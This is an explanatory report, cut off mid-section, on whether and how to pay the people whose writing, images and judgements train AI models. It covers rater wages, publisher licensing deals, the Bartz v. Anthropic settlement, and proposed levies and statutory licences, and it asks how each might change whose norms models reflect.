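# Compensating Training Data Contributors and Its Effect on Who Shapes AI Values

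## Who supplies training data and why they might be paid

Large AI models learn from things that people wrote, drew, recorded, clicked on and judged. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge set of numbers that its developer adjusts using books, news articles, forum threads and computer code, and later using people's judgements of the model's answers. Most of the people behind this material never agreed to supply it and earn nothing from it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for paying them in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, and legislators have since discussed the idea. The argument is mostly about money, but training material also shapes a model's values, meaning the norms and judgements in its answers rather than its factual knowledge. Paying for data could therefore change whose norms a model reflects.

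A contributor is anyone whose work, behaviour or judgement becomes training data, whether or not they own it. A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher, record label or platform. The two are often different parties. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe writers whose publishers license their work to AI companies without asking them. They add that commercial AI services do not disclose their training data, so writers often cannot find out whether their work was used.

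### Who contributes, and when

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Contributors include professional authors and journalists, as well as volunteers who edit Wikipedia or answer strangers' questions on Reddit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that a Reddit post earns money for others twice, when it draws advertising to Reddit and when AI firms train on scraped collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Language communities also contribute at this stage. The idioms, terms for relatives and polite ways of refusing that their speakers supply together are more than any one speaker wrote, and nobody holds the copyright in them or could bill for them.

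In post-training, developers shape a model's behaviour by training it further on example answers, ratings and written principles. Some contributors earn good money for this work. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs, which use their judgement to teach and grade models. Ordinary users also contribute, mostly without thinking of it as work. A user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down leaves a record that the developer can train on, much as clicks on search results help a search company improve its rankings.

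Retrieval happens after training, when the system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers a user's question. The documents shape that one answer but don't change the model itself. Publishers are still unhappy about this use, since a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from. Index, a product from the startup Parallel, aims to pay sources when AI agents use their work. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Index sets the payment by estimating each source's Shapley value, a measure of how much the source added.

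### Why pay at all

People who want to pay contributors tend to give one of three reasons, and the reasons pick out different people.

The argument from desert is that contributors have earned the money. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a short 2018 economics paper by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff, Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and others, contrasts two attitudes to data. One treats it as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that firms may collect and keep, while the other treats it as labour, something users produce, with the returns going mainly to them. TechTarget's entry on *data dignity*, a related term, traces it to an essay Lanier and Weyl wrote the same year. The essay called for an open market in data and for "mediators of individual data", groups that would bargain on people's behalf. Lanier later applied the idea to chatbots in an essay for USC Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence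 gets better when you turn it upside down*, which treats AI as a new way for people to collaborate, with the model finding hidden correspondences in what they made.

If people should be paid because they deserve it, payment should depend on what they contributed, including in the past, and someone has to measure those contributions. Lanier would start with the most unique and influential contributors to a model. In remarks quoted by NAB Amplify, he concedes that such a system "wouldn't necessarily account for" the billions of people whose contributions were "ambient". Leaving them out would matter a lot if the concern is a model's values, because most communities' norms probably enter the model through ambient contributions.

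Another reason to pay people for data is to encourage future contributions. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues suspected that relying on free data was one reason AI had done so little for productivity by 2018. Free services collect plenty of data about what people watch and buy, but far less about how skilled people do their jobs, because skilled people expect payment and their employers guard the records. Wührl and colleagues expect contributions of writing in general to decline if creators have no meaningful reason to keep making new work.

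On this view, a payment is worth making only if it changes what somebody does, which rules out paying for old work or paying volunteers who would have written the same article anyway. Money may also be the wrong reward, because many people write to build a reputation or advance a cause. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence fee does not help a writer who wants to become known as an expert and needs her name on the AI's answer. Payment also may not protect a creator's existing trade. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators of unequal quality who share in a platform's AI revenue. Both supply their data, and the weaker one still loses all direct sales.

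The distributive argument for payment concerns who ought to share in AI's gains, given their size. In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "digital dividend" so that consumers could "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). KQED noted at the time that Newsom did not say whether this meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) sets out the choices that such a proposal leaves open and simulates some of them. The choices include who funds the dividend, who runs it, whether it covers past data or only future data, and whether each person gets a cheque or the money goes into a pool for things like schools and roads. Pooling is more practical in one respect, because nobody has to work out what any one person's data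 was worth.

Politicians easily move from arguing about what contributors deserve to proposing payments for the general public. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article on his Senate office's website, that AI companies had "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions of people. The bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would not pay those people for their contributions. It would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and could then pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The payments would cover American babies but not a Kenyan journalist whose articles are in the training data. The bill would also have a public commission vote the shares, which is a way to influence AI companies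 that doesn't involve training data.

Companies can also distribute gains voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might make direct payments to "specific populations", and Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem it could address.

Someone who edited the Yoruba Wikipedia for years and stopped in 2019 has a good claim to payment if the aim is to give contributors what they deserve. If the aim is to encourage further contributions, she has no claim unless payment would bring her back. If the aim is fair distribution, her claim depends on where she lives and perhaps on what she earns, not on her editing.

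### Objections and replies

A common objection is that the payments would be trivial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued this in 2020 using Facebook's accounts. Facebook took in about $7 per user per quarter worldwide in 2019, and its profit per user was lower, so a dividend might pay each user a few dollars a year. The Good Men Project quotes the legal scholar Christopher Sprigman as expecting "crumbs".

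By contrast, Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner give a much-repeated estimate of $20,000 a year for a family of four. According to a business blog post (Low, 2018), they assume that AI makes up 10% of the economy and that the big data companies pay out two-thirds of their income for data, the same share that labour gets elsewhere. With a US economy of roughly $20 trillion and a population of 327 million, an even split under these assumptions gives a family of four about $16,000, which is fairly close to the estimate. The second assumption is hard to accept, because a company seems unlikely to hand over two-thirds of its income unless a law or a very strong union made it do so.

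One number averages a single company's advertising revenue over the whole world and the other assumes a hypothetical future economy, so neither measures what training data is worth. The objection still looks right for individual cheques, at least at anything like the 2019 scale, but it is much weaker for pooled money. Five dollars each would make little difference to ten million speakers of a language, but the combined $50 million would pay for a great deal of transcription and digitisation in that language.

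EFF's deeper objection is that a market in personal data would draw its sellers from poor people, who need the money most and are least able to bear the consequences. Privacy would then become something only better-off people keep. EFF found companies selling lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, about eight cents a person. International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026) describes a working example of the market EFF feared, a marketplace called Verb. Consumers there set a price on selected personal data and sell it to companies, including AI developers. Sprigman adds that once people "own" their data, companies can press them to sell it outright.

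Defenders of payment have partial answers. Lanier and Weyl's mediators could not sell a person's data permanently. Lanier and Weyl also raise the idea of a "minimum data wage" in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. That would address the price but not the pressure to disclose private information, which a higher price might well increase. A better reply is that the objection applies to people who sell private information, such as a location history, but not to a novelist who licenses a published book. A payment that goes to everyone, or to a community fund, gives nobody a reason to disclose more.

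Then there is the claim that users have already had their payment. American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends* (2019), written in reply to Newsom, puts the benefit that consumers get from free, advertising-supported platforms at $7 trillion a year. Lanier and Weyl accept that this is an exchange and doubt that it is a good one. They describe the big platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can hold down the price of what they buy. The paper with Arrieta Ibarra offers some evidence from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. When researchers there varied pay at random, the amount of work people offered changed proportionally much less than the pay did, which is the situation in which a buyer can underpay and lose little. (Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, and their paper suggests that Microsoft might gain if users saw themselves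 as producers.)

The barter also gives everyone the same free service, whether they write the best answers on a forum or only read them. AI training often involves no barter at all. A newspaper reporter whose articles a developer scraped, for example, had made no deal with that developer.

### An unusual good

Unlike most things people sell, data is non-rival, which means one developer can train on an essay without leaving any less of it for others. A price on data therefore does not ration anything scarce, but it can cover the cost of producing the next essay or compensate the writer when a model trained on the essay competes with it.

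One person's data also partly substitutes for another's. If a hundred people each post the same correct instructions for resetting a router, removing one post from the training data doesn't make the model's answer any worse, but removing all hundred may leave it unable to answer. A buyer who deals with the hundred people separately can therefore offer each of them close to zero, while together they could charge for the whole set. This is the main argument for data unions and other coalitions. P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* quotes the writer Matt Prewitt's related point that data about one person contains "deep, predictive insights" about the people around them. Anyone who sells their data cheaply therefore weakens the bargaining position of neighbours who hold out.

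Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues reply that extra data does not lose its value as fast as this suggests, because harder tasks need more data before a model can start on them. That may be true of data in bulk, but the hundredth person's router instructions still add little. Documents from a community with few written texts have fewer substitutes, so each should be worth more, though only if the developer cares how well the model does in that community's language.

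### From payment to values

Payments can affect a model's values only through a series of steps, any of which can fail. First, a payment has to change who supplies data or what developers collect. That has to change the data mix, meaning the shares of training data that come from each language, region, genre and community. The new mix then has to change the model's knowledge and perhaps its judgments.

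Paying for past work may not change anyone's behaviour, and if the aim is a wider range of voices, the money may go to the wrong people. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that licensing cannot reach most of the content in training sets and that existing deals are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. A fairer formula need not help, because in the model of two creators, switching from equal shares to shares weighted by quality moves money from the weaker creator to the stronger without changing what either supplies. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) shows that where pay depends on tracing a model's outputs to their sources, a developer can use ordinary post-training to cut the pay authors were promised, without breaking any rule.

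Developers can filter out the newly supplied text, give it little weight, or train on free material instead, in which case charging for a community's text would reduce its share of the training data. Adding a lot of Yoruba law and proverbs to pretraining can also leave a model's answers to moral questions much the same, because post-training determines so much of how it answers. The contributors with the most influence on post-training may be the raters, whom developers already pay.

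## Paying through private contracts, wages and settlements

Raters are the easiest contributors to pay, because somebody has to hire them. A developer that wants new examples or judgements usually goes to a data company, which recruits and instructs people and pays them by the hour or by the task. For existing material, such as news archives, photographs and forum threads, developers pay whoever controls access, if they pay at all, and sometimes only after a lawsuit. These payments don't require a new law, and enough have now been made to show who tends to receive the money.

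### Wages for ratings and commissioned work

Pay for this work varies widely. Raters who checked Google's AI answers for the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian in September 2025 that generalists started at $16 an hour and "super raters", who had specialist knowledge, at $21. Most of the super raters lived in the United States and worked in English. In October 2025, Mercor said its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour, 25 times the generalists' starting wage.

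Outside the United States, pay can be far lower. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. That figure is a poor guide to what a Kenyan rater earns now, because it is old and those workers did a different job from rating, labelling text to help train a filter.

The developer and its contractor choose which languages and qualifications to hire for, and usually write the guidelines that raters apply. A lawyer hired at a high wage therefore contributes knowledge of civil rights law, but probably has little say over how the model should talk about civil rights. People who are not hired to give their judgement are paid nothing, including ordinary users who press thumbs-down. Still, wages reliably produce data that would not otherwise exist, whereas licences and settlements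 mostly pay for existing work.

### Licences with publishers and platforms

In a typical licence, a developer pays for access to the archive of an aggregator, a company that gathers many contributors' data and sells or licenses it in bulk. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, compiled 73 publicly known deals from 2016 to 2025. The amounts for 57 of them are not public. Another 15 total $677.3 million, and the remaining deal, with the publisher HarperCollins, is priced at $2,500 per book.

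News publishers made the most deals and received the most money. Adding up the individual amounts in the list gives this breakdown:

| Type of content | Deals | Disclosed value |
|---|---|---|
| News | 26 | $292.0 million |
| Academic | 15 | $119.0 million |
| Images | 16 | $106.0 million |
| Posts and other user-generated content | 14 | $87.5 million |
| Health and audio | 2 | $72.8 million |

The total combines deals of different lengths, so it doesn't measure the yearly size of the market. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI makes up 37% of it, while Reddit's deal with Google, worth $60 million a year, is counted for only one year. Jia and colleagues used the low end when the public figure was a range. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than agreements, including the New York Times's case against OpenAI.

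OpenAI is a buyer in 24 entries, Google in six and the AI search company Perplexity in three. Eight buyers are unnamed. The sellers include a few publishers that work mainly in languages other than English, such as Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain and Schibsted in Norway, but no named seller is based in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large, English-language and American agreements, so it may have missed, for example, a Hindi newspaper's sale of its archive.

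Only six of the 73 deals mention a share for contributors, and of those, only the HarperCollins deal has a public figure. Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero. That fairly describes the public record, but with five of the six amounts missing, the record can't establish what creators actually received. "Contributor" is also a loose term here, because the six include Perplexity's arrangement with news publishers, which shares revenue with the publisher and not necessarily with its reporters.

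Whether a licence fee reaches a writer depends on the writer's contract with the publisher and on whether the publisher asks for the writer's consent. The Conversation reported that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis made a $10 million deal with Microsoft without its authors' knowledge. Cambridge University Press instead wrote to 20,000 authors to ask whether they wanted to opt in.

People who write material on a platform may have no contract except its terms of service. Jia and colleagues' main example is Reddit, which by their account passed none of its data licensing money to the volunteers who wrote the posts. They say Reddit had made $203 million from these licences by early 2024, but its stock market filing gave that figure as the total value of contracts running for two to three years. Split equally among the roughly 73 million people who used Reddit each day at the end of 2023,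 $203 million would be less than $3 each, so the "crumbs" objection applies here too. But Reddit, as the single recipient, could have spent some of the money on the communities that wrote the posts.

### Why contributors rarely see the money

Jia and colleagues trace the problem to lost provenance, weak bargaining power and one-off prices. Suppose a photographer uploads wedding pictures to an image-sharing site and clicks to accept terms that let the site license them to others. The site licenses a million images, including hers, to an AI developer for a lump sum, and her name is lost in the process. If the developer's model later earns a lot of money, nobody can easily show that her pictures helped to train it, and no contract would entitle her to payment even if they could.

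Jia and colleagues cite fairly strong evidence that the provenance of training data is poorly recorded. An audit of more than 1,800 datasets found that over 70% omitted licence information, and that over half of the licences present contained errors. Their evidence on bargaining is that platforms such as Google, Snap, X and Meta have rewritten their terms of service as AI companies' demand for data has grown. They also observe that the big news licences pay fixed sums, which apparently don't rise if the developer retrains on the articles or earns more from them.

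They argue that the three faults make each other worse. A contributor who cannot prove her part in a dataset has little to bargain with, so she gets a one-off payment or none, and after that she has no reason to help keep the records accurate. This seems right for scraped images. At Reddit, though, provenance is hardly the obstacle, because Reddit knows which account wrote every post and could pay by account. It doesn't need to, because its users have already given it the rights for free, and better record-keeping alone would not change that.

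Their remedy is a marketplace called the Equitable Data-Value Exchange, or EDVEX. A developer would describe a task, such as answering questions about Kenyan land law. The exchange would train small test models on samples from many sellers to predict which combination of sources would most improve the full-size model. The sellers of those sources would then form a temporary union for that task. Developers could bid for the bundle or pay a price tied to the predicted improvement, and might add a share of later revenue. The union would divide the money according to how much each member's data contributed, possibly using Shapley values as Index does. Records of the data's origin would stay attached to it throughout.

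Nobody has built or piloted this. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might tailor their data to the test and that running small experiments on millions of datasets could cost too much. They also say they have no firm answer to falling prices for data that many people could supply.

The exchange also has a limitation as a way to broaden whose norms a model reflects, because it pays for improvement on tasks that a paying developer has chosen. A community whose knowledge no developer wants to test would earn nothing, however good its data.

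It also depends on developers buying data that they could perhaps scrape. Jia and colleagues argue that legal risk gives them a reason to buy. They note that Meta settled two privacy cases for $1.4 billion and $725 million, each more than all the publicly priced data deals combined.

### Contributor funds at image, music and voice companies

Some aggregators pay their contributors a share. The list of 73 deals includes Adobe, which trained its image generator on pictures from its Adobe Stock library. It also includes the AI music company Mubert and the voice company ElevenLabs, which share revenue with musicians and voice actors. Paying contributors is easier for these companies than for Reddit or a news archive. They already had an account for each contributor and a way to send royalties, so they mostly need to choose a formula for the AI payment.

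Shutterstock announced a contributor fund in October 2022, alongside an expanded partnership with OpenAI. When a developer buys a dataset, the fund pays contributors a share in proportion to how much of their content the dataset includes. Adobe based its first contributor bonus, in 2023, on both how many images a person had in the library and how often customers had licensed them. Paying by volume rewards people who upload many near-identical pictures, and paying by past sales rewards those who supply what advertisers already wanted. Neither formula gives extra weight to a rare subject, such as a festival that only three photographers have covered.

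Shutterstock is the seller in eight of the 73 deals, yet Jia and colleagues record none of the eight as sharing revenue. Their count of six revenue-sharing deals is therefore probably too low, though correcting it would not change the general pattern. Contributor funds also pay only people who upload to a participating library, so the couple in the wedding photographs and the tailor who designed the clothes get nothing.

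### Charges per crawl and per answer

A website can instead charge crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, launched a service for this called Pay Per Crawl. The site owner sets a price per request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare either confirms that the crawler will pay or sends back a "payment required" message with the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

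Charging crawlers by the page lets small publishers sell access without hiring lawyers or negotiating with OpenAI, but the sums may be small. At one cent a page, a local news site with 5,000 pages would earn $50 each time a crawler read the whole site. The payment goes to the site owner, so a forum's members are no better off than Reddit's. It also doesn't cover pages that Common Crawl or a developer copied years ago, and a developer can decline to pay and leave the site out.

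Per-use payments cover retrieval rather than training. Index works this way, as do the revenue shares that Perplexity and the startup ProRata offer news publishers. A publisher earns more when its articles appear in more answers, so its income depends on what users ask about. A newspaper in a language with few paying AI users would earn little, even if a model relied heavily on it for that language. Because retrieval doesn't change the model, these payments have no direct connection to its values.

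### The Bartz settlement as a payment scheme

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which is more than twice the disclosed value of the deals that Jia and colleagues collected. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The court ruled that training on the books was fair use, meaning it was lawful without permission, but left the downloading for trial. The two sides settled before the trial.

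The payment is therefore for piracy, not training, though press reports often blur the two. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as paying authors after using pirated copies to train Claude. But Anthropic has told the court that it did not train any commercially released model on any part of the two pirated collections. Its models may still have been trained on the same books, since Anthropic also bought and scanned printed copies. So most of the money authors have received from AI companies was not, strictly, payment for contributing to a model.

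The settlement is still worth studying as a way of distributing money, because it had to identify and pay the owners of nearly half a million books. None of the $1.5 billion can go back to Anthropic. Each eligible book with a valid claim gets an equal share, so a short poetry collection receives as much as a bestseller. On 20 July, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín accepted the plan in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which estimated the payment at about $3,000 per book.

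The judge awarded $101.6 million in lawyers' fees, less than the $187.5 million they had requested, and set aside about $21 million for expenses, including the cost of running the scheme. That leaves roughly $1.38 billion for rightsholders. By mid-April they had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3%. That comes to about $3,130 per claimed book, before interest and later claims. The reduction in lawyers' fees accounts for about $195 of that.

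With a fixed fund, every new claim reduces everyone else's payment. In March, when rightsholders had claimed only 54% of the books, the Authors Guild estimated the payment at about $4,876 per book. A rush of late claims then brought it back towards $3,000. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), final participation was far above the average for American class actions, which some estimates put below 10%.

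In November 2026, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70% of each book's award, would go out in the week of 23 November. This instalment is $2,203.56 per book. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the remainder at around $930. Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to make its last payment into the fund, but according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* page, it must now pay within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place in November.

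There will be no payments after that. The settlement covers only what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025 and gives it no licence to train on the books in future. Some authors asked the judge for more, including a licensing scheme and credit in Claude's answers, but she ruled that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement.

### Dividing the money for one book

Most books have at least two parties with a claim. If the author transferred the right to copy the book to a publisher in return for royalties, both count as owners under the settlement. For novels, general non-fiction and university press books, the author and publisher each get half by default. A sole author would get roughly $1,565, which is about four hours' pay at the rate offered to the civil rights attorney. Co-authors divide the author's half equally, so two co-authors would get about $780 each.

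Under the even split, a publisher with 10,000 eligible titles would receive more than $15 million. Either side can ask for a different split by producing the contract.

There is no default split for textbooks and other educational works, because their contracts vary so much. Each claimant states the percentage they believe they are owed and may send in the contract to support it. If the parties disagree, the settlement administrator tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, a court-appointed official called a Special Master decides, and nobody can appeal the decision.

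These rules treat authors and publishers alike, but publishers have contracts departments, while an author may have to search for old contracts at home. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that Kim Pawlak, who runs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, asked the judge to "consider and acknowledge the inherent burden on authors". The association also complained that the process was confusing, buggy and favoured publishers, according to PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The association is not a party to the case, and these are its allegations, not findings.

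Individual authors describe similar trouble. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, published an October email to the administrator about seven books still listed as disputed, although the author and publisher had agreed on the shares and both had said so. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reports that the first payment would cover only books whose rightsholders all agreed.

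A dispute between an author and a publisher delays the money for both. The delay probably hurts an author more than a large publisher, and gives the author a reason to accept a poor offer. A scheme that pays through existing contracts will have this problem wherever the contracts are old, missing or unclear.

### Which books and authors qualified

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Authors in most countries don't need to register a work to own its copyright, so the registration rule accounted for most of the exclusions.

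The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* reports that Anthropic downloaded about 7 million files, which came to about 4 million different works once the lawyers removed duplicates. About 2.5 million of those works were in languages other than English, and most of these had no US registration. The final list of 482,460 books is about 12% of the 4 million. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* puts claimed books at about 7% of the pirated total, but that total includes the duplicates. Even if every book on the list were in English, at least two-thirds of the 1.5 million English works would not have qualified.

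According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the settlement was not limited to Americans. A Nigerian novelist could claim if her New York publisher had registered her book with the US Copyright Office. If she had published the same novel only in Lagos, probably nobody would have registered it, and she would get nothing.

The rule was partly legal in origin, since owners who register in time can seek statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of loss. It also made the scheme workable. Using American registrations and book numbers, the administrator sent notices to possible owners of 99.5% of the listed books, and the whole operation, including lawyers, cost about 8% of the fund. A compensation scheme that starts from a register like this will pay only the people it covers, but designers will be tempted to use one because it is the cheapest way to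 find people.

The judge overruled objections from eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi. She held that people outside the settlement have no standing to object to it and that owners of unlisted books keep their right to sue Anthropic. But without a timely US registration, an owner cannot claim statutory damages in an American court and would have to prove the actual harm from the copying. For one Italian novel, that amount might not cover even the initial legal fees.

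Some contributors also could not claim even when the book was on the list. According to the Authors Guild, translators could claim if they earned royalties but not if they worked for a flat fee. Most contributors to anthologies could not claim either, because a publisher's registration of the collection usually doesn't cover the individual stories and essays in it. Audiobook narrators typically receive no payment.

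Language was a barrier even for people who qualified. An author named Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, told the court that she could not understand the notice and that nobody had supplied a translation. The English notice included one line of Spanish, with a phone number and web address for a Spanish version. Esquivel, who had also suffered a stroke, wanted to leave the settlement and keep her right to sue. The judge allowed her to withdraw seven weeks after the deadline.

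## Paying through levies, statutory licences and liability rules

A private deal or settlement binds only the company that signed it. A government could instead make every AI company pay. It could impose a levy, a charge that is usually a percentage of revenue and goes into a common fund. It could also create a statutory licence, under which the law itself permits companies to use works in return for a set payment. Either way, the money would normally go through collecting societies, which collect fees for many rightsholders and pass them on.

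Both measures take some control away from owners. Copyright normally gives an owner an exclusive right, so others need her permission and she can refuse at any price. Under a liability rule, others can use her work without asking but must pay her. Owners tend to dislike this, and the makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, have tried to avoid it by using only licensed material. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that they have in effect built a levy out of contracts, and that contracts cannot force anyone else to join. The large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worth running, would never join voluntarily.

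Whether developers would welcome a compulsory scheme depends largely on whether they can already train for free.

### Whether training needs permission

In the United States, the dispute is about fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers in June 2025, one in the Bartz case and the other in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The judge in the Meta case nevertheless wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. He attributed Meta's win to the plaintiffs' weak arguments. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a US developer has good reason to expect to win but cannot be sure.

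In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the owner has opted out. Opting out effectively is hard. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free copyright licences, criticises the lack of an agreed standard for it. Crawlers ignore existing tools, such as the robots.txt file that lists which pages they should leave alone.

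The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided how these rules apply to language models. On 3 November 2026, one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), gave a non-binding opinion in the first such case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, which began with a publisher's complaint in a Hungarian court about Google's Gemini chatbot. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. His views appear to favour developers, because he accepts that training involves copying but says the exception for text and data mining can cover it without unreasonable harm to owners.

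Szpunar was more sympathetic to publishers on retrieval. In his view, a chatbot that retrieves a news article is using it online, and the separate right EU law gives press publishers can apply to that use. If the judges agree, publishers' best claim will be over a use that doesn't change the model.

In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to issue an interim injunction against OpenAI in a lawsuit brought by the news agency ANI. The judge found, provisionally, that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles fell under fair dealing, an exemption that covers private use and research. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from many sources. That is a good argument against making developers negotiate with every owner, but a much weaker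 one against a single licence covering everything, which an Indian government committee had proposed seven months earlier.

These rulings affect even contributors who never go to court, because they determine what a contributor can threaten to do. Suppose a developer wants a regional newspaper's archive. If training is lawful without permission, the newspaper can only put the archive behind a paywall, which doesn't affect copies the developer already has. The developer would pay for convenient access but not for the right to train. If training needs permission, the newspaper can also sue. A developer facing a one-in-five chance of owing $1 million would have reason to pay up to about $200,000 for a licence, and somewhat more to avoid legal fees.

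A right to refuse mostly helps owners of large archives that are hard to replace. It does little for someone who wrote a set of router instructions when a hundred similar sets exist, and nothing for the speakers of a language, because no one needs their permission to use it.

### Training in another country

Even where the law favours owners, a court may find that it does not apply. Wyber (2026) points out in *Apply AI?* that most of the training that matters for copyright takes place outside Europe. A European rule about training may therefore not cover most of it.

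The Indian judge held that Indian law applied to OpenAI because it had accessed ANI's articles from India. OpenAI challenged that finding on 21 November. It argues that merely accessing an article does not infringe copyright and that the training took place on servers abroad. ANI replies that the training starts with taking articles from its website in India. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). If OpenAI wins, Indian publishers could be unable to challenge foreign training in their own courts, even though OpenAI has a very large number of users in India.

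A Munich court ruled the other way when GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued the AI music company Suno. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, says the court applied American law to the training that took place in America. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that Hubig uses the ruling to argue that a rule about training alone is too narrow. She would instead charge for generating content in the EU, because EU law applies to that wherever the developer trained the model.

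Her reasoning seems sound. A developer can move its training to a permissive country fairly easily, but it can escape a charge on European sales only by giving up European customers. For this reason, most of the newer proposals attach the payment to selling or using a model.

On 24 November, an Australian parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report. In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia. It also asks for strong penalties. Read literally, the recommendation would cover few of the models Australians use, since the biggest developers do most of their training elsewhere. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Karnika Bansal (2026) notes that the report doesn't explain how a payment mechanism would work, and that the committee wants both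 stronger copyright and more AI investment. The government expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. The law firm Shine is also investigating a class action against several developers. Bansal sees a tension between the two efforts, because training could go ahead at a price under a payment scheme, while the claimants in a class action would argue that it should never have happened without consent.

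### Five schemes compared

Several proposals are more definite. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open knowledge, published a detailed scheme in November 2026. The German government, the Indian committee and Creative Commons have each proposed something different. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the economist Joshua Gans, proposes a rule that involves no fund.

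| Scheme | Trigger | Payer | Base | Recipients | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future's fund | Selling access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content | The seller, wherever it is based | A percentage of EU revenue from model access | Creators and rightsholders; libraries, archives, museums, open projects and public media | Only by restricting access, for example with a paywall |
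| Germany's proposal | Generating content in the EU that competes with human work | The provider of the AI service | No announced rate or formula | Rightsholders who release their work for training | Yes, but the owner gives up the payment |
| India's mandatory licence | Earning revenue from a model trained on copyrighted work | The developer | A share of revenue | Registered rightsholders | No |
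| Creative Commons' fund | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The open information ecosystem, with no individual claims | Yes, through opt-outs and access controls |
| Gans's rule | An owner's loss of profits | The developer that caused the loss | The profits lost | The owner who lost them | No |

### Open Future's fund and Mistral's levy

The European Commission wants creators to earn more from AI and developers to have easier access to creators' work. Open Future argues that these aims conflict as long as each developer has to negotiate with each owner. It proposes a fund that would replace these separate negotiations. Developers would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into the fund and, in return, could train on anything publicly available, even if the owner had opted out under Article 4.

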